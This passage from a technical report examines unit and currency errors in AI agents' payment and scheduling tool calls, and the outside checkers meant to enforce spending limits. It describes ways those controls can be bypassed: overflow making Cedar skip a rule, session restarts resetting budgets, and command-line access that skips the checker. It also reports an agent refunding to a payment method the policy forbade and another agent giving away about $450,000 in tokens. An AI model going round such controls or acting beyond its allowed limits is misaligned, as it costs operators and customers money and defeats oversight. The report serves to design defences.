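"else": { "properties": { "value": { "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]{2}$" } } }
```

If the tool accepts only dollars and yen, this rule requires two decimal places for dollars and none for yen. An agent thinking in cents has no reason to add a decimal point, so it would enter a $42 refund as "4200", which the rule rejects. PayPal's pattern allows whole numbers, so it would accept "4200" as $4,200.

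The two-decimal rule can fail because some providers force a model's output to fit the schema as the model writes. If the model has written "4200", the easiest way to satisfy the schema is to finish with "4200.00". The call then passes as $4,200 without triggering the useful error message. With these providers, the tool needs another check on the amount.

Other rules catch only some mistakes. Stripe pays out Hungarian forints only in whole forints but counts the amount in hundredths, so the number must be a multiple of 100. A schema can require this. It would reject 10 from an agent that meant 10 forints, but it would accept 1000 from an agent that meant 1,000 forints, and the recipient would get only 10 forints.

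### Self-describing text

A time such as 2027-07-01T09:00:00-04:00 follows RFC 3339, an internet standard for timestamps. It includes its offset from UTC, puts the year first and can't be mistaken for a number of seconds or milliseconds. This format is enough for a deadline that is a single instant, such as the expiry of a payment permission.

Durations can also be written as text, using the ISO 8601 standard. "PT30S" means 30 seconds, so an agent that writes it can't make a tool wait for 30,000 seconds by mistake. But M means months before the letter T and minutes after it, so "PT30M" is half an hour and "P30M" is two and a half years. A format check accepts both. A maximum would catch the error, but JSON Schema's `maximum` applies only to numbers, so the tool has to convert the duration to a number before checking it.

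A future meeting needs more than a UTC offset, because a place's offset can change. Suppose the United States adopted permanent winter time before July 2027. New York would then be five hours behind UTC in July instead of four, and a meeting stored as 09:00:00-04:00 would begin at 8:00 a.m. local time, though the people invited would still expect it at 9:00. Weekly meetings have this problem even under current law. If an agent repeats a 9:00 a.m. New York meeting with the winter offset of -05:00, the meeting moves to 10:00 when the clocks go forward on March 14, 2027.

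The remedy is to store the name of the time zone, such as America/New_York, and look up the offset when the time comes. The name alone isn't always sufficient either. When the clocks go back and 1:30 a.m. occurs twice, only the offset shows which one the user chose. RFC 9557, a newer standard, therefore allows both:

```
2027-07-01T09:00:00-04:00[America/New_York]
```

A timestamp can include both a UTC offset and a time zone name. If the zone's clock rules change and the two contradict each other, the software can ask the user which to keep. But the current `date-time` format in JSON Schema follows RFC 3339, which has no place for the name, so a validator that enforces the format would reject a timestamp that includes it. A copy of the planned next version of JSON Schema, hosted by the documentation company Mintlify, follows RFC 9557 instead, which allows the name but doesn't require it.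 A scheduling tool that needs the name should therefore have a separate, required field for it.

### An annotation that software reads

With an annotation, the schema states the unit and the call contains only the number. The JSON Schema project plans to reserve names beginning with `x-` for such additions, so `"x-unit": "cent"` would remain valid in the next release. UCUM is a standard set of codes for physical units, such as `mg` for milligram and `[lb_av]` for pound. It doesn't cover currencies, which need their ISO 4217 codes.

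Other software can use an annotation before the agent starts, but the annotation does not prevent the model from sending 42, because validators ignore keywords they don't recognise. In the shop where the check counted in cents and the payment system in dollars, a setup program could read the units of the cap and the refund tool, detect that they differ, and either convert one to match the other or keep the agent from starting. The same annotation could supply the unit types for a language like F#, so the number would get its unit when it entered the program.

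A keyword for units or currencies works only if the software reading the schema supports it. Dusseault and colleagues warn that developers can't expect this of other people's software when they have added the keyword themselves. One program might look for `x-unit` and another for `x-currency`. An internet draft for JSON Structure, a separate proposal, would standardise annotations for units and currencies. Even a standard annotation is fixed in the schema, so a tool that handles several currencies still needs a currency field in each call. Labels can also be wrong, as Chargebee's "in cents" is for amounts in yen.

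### How payment protocols state a limit

Protocols for agent payments already use structured values, but in different units. Agentic Commerce and the current version of AP2 express amounts in minor units, such as cents. x402, which pays with digital tokens, uses the token's smallest unit. The dollar token USDC has six decimal places, so its smallest unit is one millionth of a token.

| Protocol | $100 | Expiry |
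|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce | 10000 | Text in UTC, ending in Z |
| AP2 | 10000 | Seconds since the start of 1970 |
| x402, paying in USDC | 100000000 | Seconds since the start of 1970 |

An agent that copied 10000 from Agentic Commerce to x402 would offer one cent instead of $100. Copying a $100 limit from x402, where it is written as 100000000, to Agentic Commerce would turn it into $1 million. A program that connects the two protocols therefore has to convert the amount as well as copy the currency.

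Somebody also has to turn the user's words into these fields. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's provider does this and the user approves the resulting limits before the agent begins. In its example, the user asks the agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The structured limits allow 15 minutes of searching and forbid any purchase. They add a time limit the user didn't ask for and omit the $30 limit, which shows why the user should see them.

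Asking a user to approve a tool call helps catch unit errors only if the user can see the units. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before a call. A customer is unlikely to notice an error if the application displays "amount: 4200", but the error is obvious if it displays "$4,200.00". The application can format the amount this way only if the interface states the unit and currency, and it has to use the same conversion as the payment system.

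### Evidence for the remedies

Reasoning and engineering practice support these remedies, but neither the standards nor tianpan.co reports an experiment that changes only an argument's name or type and counts the resulting unit errors. The blog's explanation of why names help is plausible, since models write from left to right, but the blog includes no measurements.

The closest test is research-hub's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, which gave 24 models the schemas of six demonstration tools. It ran 20 trials for each model and schema keyword to see whether the models followed rules such as lists of permitted values and if/then conditions. A model that doesn't follow if/then conditions will keep sending calls that fail the decimal rule above, but even a model that follows every keyword can send the wrong amount.

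*Agent-Diff* found a benefit from documentation, and the comparisons by Sasaki and colleagues found one from spelled-out units. Neither study varied the names of a tool's arguments, so these results are only indirect evidence about the effect of those names.

Researchers could test the four remedies directly by building five versions of one refund tool, one with a bare `amount` and one with each remedy, and giving agents the same requests in dollars and yen. tianpan.co recommends including requests whose wording conflicts with the tool's unit, and grading against the exact amount because a model acting as judge may share the agent's misreading. If agents made errors in 3% of runs with a bare amount and 1% with a better name, the researchers would need about 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

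## Can a checker outside the model enforce the limit?

Labelling a number with its unit doesn't stop an agent from spending too much, so some program also has to block payments over the limit. An outside checker is ordinary software that tests a proposed tool call against a limit before the call runs. It is separate from the model, so the agent can't rewrite its rules. The small program in the $42 refund example was an outside checker, but it failed because it counted in a different unit from the payment system.

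### A daily cap in three currencies

Suppose an agent may spend €500 a day. For each purchase, the checker goes through six steps:

1. It reads the amount and the currency from the tool call, and refuses the call if either is missing.
2. It attaches a unit to the amount, using a source that the agent can't change, such as the operator's own list of tools and their units.
3. It converts the amount to euros at an exchange rate with a timestamp, after checking that the rate is recent enough.
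4. It adds the result to the day's earlier spending.
5. It compares the new total with the cap.
6. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

The table shows three purchases at assumed rates of €0.90 per dollar and €0.006 per yen.

| Time (UTC) | Purchase | In euros | Day's total in UTC | Day's total in Berlin, in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | €180 | €180 | €180 | €180 |
| 15:00 | $220 | €198 | €378 | €378 |
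| 23:30 | ¥25,000 | €150 | €528 | €150 |

If the day follows UTC, the last purchase takes the total to €528 and the checker should refuse it. If the day follows Berlin time, which is an hour ahead of UTC in winter, the purchase happens at 00:30 the next day. The agent has spent nothing yet that day, so the checker should allow it. The limit therefore has to specify a time zone.

"A day" could also mean any period of 24 hours. The agent would then have to wait until just after 09:00 UTC the next morning, when the €180 purchase is more than 24 hours old. The yen purchase would then bring the total to €348. This version is stricter, but it prevents an agent from spending €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after, which the other two versions allow.

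Converting currencies correctly matters as much as the clock. A checker that added amounts in minor units without converting them would get 18,000 + 22,000 + 25,000 = 65,000 and treat this as €650. Here the mistake makes the cap too strict, but with pounds it would make the cap too loose, because a £450 purchase would count as €450 when it costs €504 at €1.12 per pound. The checker should also convert each purchase only once and store the result. If it converted the dollar purchase again later, at €0.95 per dollar, the total would rise by €11 without any new spending.

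Agents can also send several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example with three transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. A checker that counts only completed transfers allows all three, because its total is still zero when they arrive. Counting each transfer when the agent requests it lets the checker refuse the third.

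### Amazon's policy engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an outside checker for agents, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call, and the checker lets the call through only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its system for confining agents (Raman, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, 2026).

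AWS derives the type of each value from the tool's schema, as AWS's *Schema constraints* describes:

| Type in the tool's schema | Type in Cedar | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number | Long | About −9.2 to 9.2 quintillion |
| Number | Decimal | Up to four decimal places |
| Text | String | Any text |
| True or false | Bool | True or false |

None of these types has a unit or a currency. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains the condition `context.input.amount < 500` as a limit of $500, though the condition doesn't specify a currency. If the refund tool counts in cents, the same condition blocks every refund of $5 or more. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* acknowledges the problem. In its example, a written limit of $2,500 becomes `context.input.amount <= 2500`, which compares the amount "in whatever units the tool declares".

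The four decimal places can also be too few. A rate of €0.00612 per yen needs five, and an amount of USDC can need six.

Very large numbers can also cause the checker to skip a limit. According to Cedar's documentation, the checker ignores any rule that produces an error, as happens when a sum is outside the range of a Long. Suppose a payment tool counts a token with 18 decimal places in its smallest unit, so that 8 tokens are 8 quintillion units. If a rule that forbids payments above a cap adds a fee of 2 tokens, the total of 10 quintillion is too large for a Long. The checker would ignore the rule, and the payment would go through if another rule permitted it. Operators can avoid this by putting the cap in the rule that permits payments, because the checker would then ignore the permission and refuse the payment.

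Cedar handles time better than money. It has separate types for instants and durations, both precise to a millisecond, and a rule can't use either as a plain number. But a date in a tool call arrives as text, and Cedar's validator lets a rule convert text to an instant only if the date is written into the rule itself. So a rule can compare the current time with a fixed deadline, but it can check a flight date that the agent chose only by matching the text against a simple pattern such as `2026-12-*`.

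AWS's *Time-based policy support* explains that the rules also have to use UTC, because the checker doesn't convert between time zones. A Berlin office that allows refunds from 9:00 to 17:00 local time needs one rule for 8:00 to 16:00 UTC in winter and another for 7:00 to 15:00 UTC in summer. Turnkey, a digital wallet company, lets customers name a time zone, and its software adjusts when the clocks change.

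### Can AWS's checker enforce the €500 cap?

A standard Cedar rule applies to one call at a time, so it can cap a single payment but not a day's spending. In 2026 AWS added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. A sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and forbids any new transfer that would bring the total to 3000.

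This nearly implements the €500 cap. The rule adds plain numbers, so someone has to convert all amounts to euros first. The period can't be longer than 24 hours, and it rolls forward continuously instead of restarting at midnight. The total also covers only one session, meaning a series of calls with the same identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that the calling software supplies this identifier and can restart the count by starting a new session. An agent that restarts after a crash, as Lobstar Wilde did, could therefore get a new budget.

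An operator who needs a true daily cap has to keep the running total in a separate program or in the payment system. That program can also convert currencies, and every session can use the same total.

### Proving that a call follows the rules

Many company policies contain conditions that depend on each other. An airline may allow a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, has insurance or holds a certain type of ticket. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) checked such policies with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

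They first translated the written policy into logical formulas. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, a language model extracted the relevant facts from the conversation and the call, such as the booking time. The solver, Z3, tested whether these facts were compatible with the policy. If they weren't, the software blocked the call and sent the agent the conflicting conditions. The agent could revise its plan up to three times.

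Winston and colleagues tested this on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, and ran each task four times. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and GPT-4o extracted the facts. The share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half without the solver to 29% with it. The agent also completed slightly more tasks and did so more consistently. Without the solver, its chance of succeeding in all four attempts was 40% lower than its chance of succeeding in a single attempt, compared with 26% lower when the solver was used.

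Winston and colleagues don't break down the remaining 29% by cause. GPT-4o could have given the solver a wrong fact, or the formulas could have left out part of the policy.

Missing facts are a particular risk with this method because the solver allows a call if any values for them would make it legal. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 4200 under a $100 cap, and the list of facts to extract doesn't include the currency. The solver allows the call because the refund would be under the cap if it were in yen, worth $28 at the rates above. The list for each tool therefore has to include the currency and the unit.

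*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also uses a solver but checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model write a different one. "Temporal" here refers to the order of actions, not to clocks or time zones. For example, a rule might require the agent to identify a customer before opening an order.

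Agent-C can also look up facts in the tool's own records. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C checking the request against the recorded payment method, the agent refused. A similar lookup could supply the currency of the original charge.

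Kamath and colleagues tested two leading models of 2025 on retail and airline tasks:

| Model | Rules followed, without Agent-C | Rules followed, with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

A completed task counts only if the agent also followed the rules. The 100% figure follows from the design, since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a formal rule. It doesn't show that the formal rules were complete or that the numbers in them had the right units.

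Making the model try again could also produce a wrong amount. If an agent sends 420000 cents for a $42 refund and the cap is 10000, the model might correct the unit and send 4200, or it might send 10000, which satisfies the rule but overpays the customer by $58. Kamath and colleagues describe rules about identity and payment methods, where a compliant alternative is more likely to be the right one.

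### Errors in translating a policy

Most company policies are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to turn them into formal rules. Winston and colleagues tried several ways to do this with language models. When a model wrote the formulas directly, errors often kept them from running. When the model could repair them, they ran but left out many essential conditions. An AWS tool then produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover roughly 95% of the policy.

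Even that version had serious gaps. The policy allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and the tool translated this as

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

This formula has no effect on a customer who booked three days ago. It doesn't forbid the cancellation, so the solver let it through. To a person, the written rule implies that later cancellations need some other justification, but a solver needs this as an explicit condition:

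cancellation allowed → booked within 24 hours, or another listed reason applies

Winston and colleagues fixed such gaps by hand. They also had to add conversions between timestamps, which the automatic translation had left out.

AWS lets customers write rules in ordinary language and uses a model to translate them. According to AWS's security blog, a program then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and a second analysis looks for logical problems. Neither step can detect that the author meant dollars while the tool counts in cents. AWS advises customers to review each translated rule next to the original sentence, because validation doesn't confirm that the rule matches the author's intention.

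The original sentence can also be ambiguous. One of AWS's examples bans transfers if the amount "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. Small differences in wording can also change whether a total equal to the limit is allowed. The $50,000 rule allows a total of exactly 50,000, while the five-minute rule refuses a total of exactly 3000. Under a €500 cap, the first wording would allow a purchase that brings the total to exactly €500.00, and the second would refuse it.

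In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service in which a model drafts rules from a company's documents and records. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, AWS promises to use mathematical logic to prove that agents stay within those rules. Such a proof can cover every possible call, which no set of tests can do. But a proof that no refund above 2500 gets through holds whether the tool counts in dollars or cents, so it would not catch a unit error.

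The proof also applies only to calls that pass through the checker. An agent with a command line and a payment password could bypass the checker, so Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations that the company hasn't approved (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

### A language model as the checker

Fixed rules can't easily determine whether a value makes sense for a particular request. A $95 refund is under a $100 cap but wrong if the customer asked for $42. A language model can read the request and compare the amounts.

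*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a simulation where an agent can practise a task before using real tools. Ordinary software first checks each call against the schema, then a separate helper model judges whether the values make sense. For example, a tool for stock prices may need a ticker symbol such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." passes the schema check because it is valid text, but the helper should reject it.

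| Helper model | Correct values accepted | Format errors found | Errors of meaning found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Confusing cents with dollars is an error of meaning. The figures don't separate unit errors from other errors, so the helpers could find more or fewer than 71% of unit errors. All three helpers are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

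Zhang and colleagues use Gecko for practice runs, where missing an error in three or four of every ten cases is acceptable. When a practice run succeeds, the agent receives the plan as guidance, then carries out the task with real tools. This raised GPT-4o's score on a standard test of tool use from 76.9% to 84.6%. But Gecko can't enforce a spending cap, because the agent doesn't have to follow the plan and Gecko doesn't block its real calls.

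A helper model would be more useful as an addition to fixed rules. It could stop a $95 refund for a $42 request, and the fixed rule would still enforce the cap if the helper made a mistake. But the helper adds nothing if it misreads the unit in the same way as the agent.

### When the agent supplies the label

The main weakness of outside checkers is that they often depend on the agent for their information. For example, an agent with a limit of €100 per purchase might find an item for £95, which is €106.40 at €1.12 per pound. If the agent mistakes the currency and sends 95 with the label EUR, the checker allows the call because €95 is under the limit. It has not verified that the price is in euros.

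The result depends on how the payment system uses the label. If it pays exactly €95, the cap holds and the shop receives too little. If the call authorises the shop to charge its listed price, the shop charges £95, which exceeds the cap.

Solver-aided checking has the same weakness, because a language model extracts the facts that the solver checks. If GPT-4o reads £95 as €95, the solver applies the limit correctly but to the wrong amount.

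One remedy is to pass values by reference. The agent sends an invoice or offer number, and the payment tool looks up the amount and currency in the seller's record. The agent never retypes the amount, so it can't change the unit, but it can still choose the wrong invoice.

AWS's rules allow a weaker version of this. A sample rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned in the same session, so the agent can't invent an account number. An operator could write a similar rule for amounts, but it would compare only the numbers, so it would work only if both tools used the same unit. If the lookup returns 4200 in cents and the payment tool counts in dollars, the rule allows a payment of $4,200 instead of $42.

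The operator can also take the labels from the tools or a central list instead of from the agent. The agent then doesn't have to guess the label on every call, and a person can test the one label that is used. For example, the operator can send 100 to a test version of the payment system and see whether it moves $1 or $100. However, a wrong label in the list affects every payment, while an agent may make the mistake only occasionally.

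A checker can also look for values that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, which works well when there is a record to compare with. If the order was for $42 and the agent refunds $4,200, the ratio of exactly 100 is a strong sign of a unit error. Without such a record, the checker can only compare the refund with past ones. If ordinary refunds range from $5 to $500, a $5 refund that goes out as $500 looks normal. The method also misses most currency errors.

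Finally, the checker can ask a person to confirm the payment. For the yen purchase, a useful message would be "¥25,000, about €150. Total for December 5 (UTC): €528 of €500." The checker must build this message from trusted labels, since a person who sees only the agent's summary would approve the agent's mistake. No published study appears to measure how often people notice a wrong unit in such a message.

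### The cost of refusing correct calls

Wheatley reports that many companies have a person approve an agent's important decisions, and that users complain because their agents are constantly waiting for approval. Requiring approval only for suspicious payments reduces the delay, but most of those payments may be correct.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and misreads the unit in 30 of them, as in the invented estimate given earlier. A checker that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly stops 1% of the correct payments will stop 27 incorrect payments and about 100 correct ones. Only about one in five stopped payments is incorrect, so a reviewer could easily fall into the habit of approving everything.

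In the airline tasks, the solver's refusals reduced the number of correct calls as well as invalid ones, though Winston and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, in which a language model checks the agent's output. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard lowered the share of completed tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. An accurate checker can therefore help an agent finish its work, because a clear refusal gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

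A cap on total spending can turn one harmless error into a series of refusals. Suppose a tool counts in dollars and an agent that wants to transfer $600 sends 60000, the amount in cents. AWS's $50,000 rule refuses the call. According to AWS's article on writing such rules, refused attempts still count towards the total. The agent's corrected transfer of 600 would then bring the total to $60,600, and the rule would refuse that too, for up to 12 hours. AWS's reference documentation instead describes refused calls as a separate kind of event, which this total would exclude. An operator should test which description is right before relying on the rule.

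Operators can estimate the number of false refusals before they enforce a rule. AWS's checker has a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them, and Greenlight lists the past calls that a new rule would have blocked. If a limit of $2,500 blocks nearly every refund in the record, the rule is probably in dollars and the tool in cents. A cap that is 100 times too high is harder to find this way because it blocks nothing, and a correct cap also blocks nothing if all the past refunds were within the limit.

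### Which defences would have stopped Moonwell and Lobstar Wilde?

The two incidents from February 2026 had different causes, and only one of these defences would clearly have worked for both.

| Defence | Moonwell's $1.12 price | Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labels from a trusted source | Yes, if the label was correct | No, the unit was right |
| Cap on each payment, in dollars | No, the price itself was wrong | Yes |
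| Amount must match an earlier tool result | No | Yes |
| Alarm for a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000 | No, the factor was about 1,964 | Unclear, the factor is uncertain |
| Alarm for any very unusual value | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | No, people had approved the change | Probably |

At Moonwell, the check had to be on the price feed, because no agent was acting and so there were no tool calls to check. A rule rejecting any sudden price change of more than 50% would have blocked the fall from about $2,200 to $1.12. The checker would also have needed the power to act immediately, without waiting five days for a vote.

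Under such a rule, if the token's real price fell by 60% in a crash, the checker would reject the correct price, and users could borrow at the old price against collateral that had lost most of its value. Pausing new loans until a person confirms the price would be safer. The rule also would not have caught Aave's 2.85% error.

The simplest defence for Lobstar Wilde was a cap of $1,000 per gift. The agent usually gave away a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, so the cap would have blocked its transfer of about $450,000 without affecting its normal behaviour. The checker would have had to convert tokens to dollars, but even if it had used a price that was too low by a factor of 100, it would have valued the gift at about $4,500 and blocked it.

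A rule letting the agent send only as many tokens as it had just bought would have more directly addressed the cause, which was that the agent confused its purchase with its balance. By the developer's account, the purchase of roughly 35,000 tokens and the transfer happened in the same session, so a checker would have had both amounts even though the agent had lost its earlier history. But the developer had set no limit for a checker to enforce.
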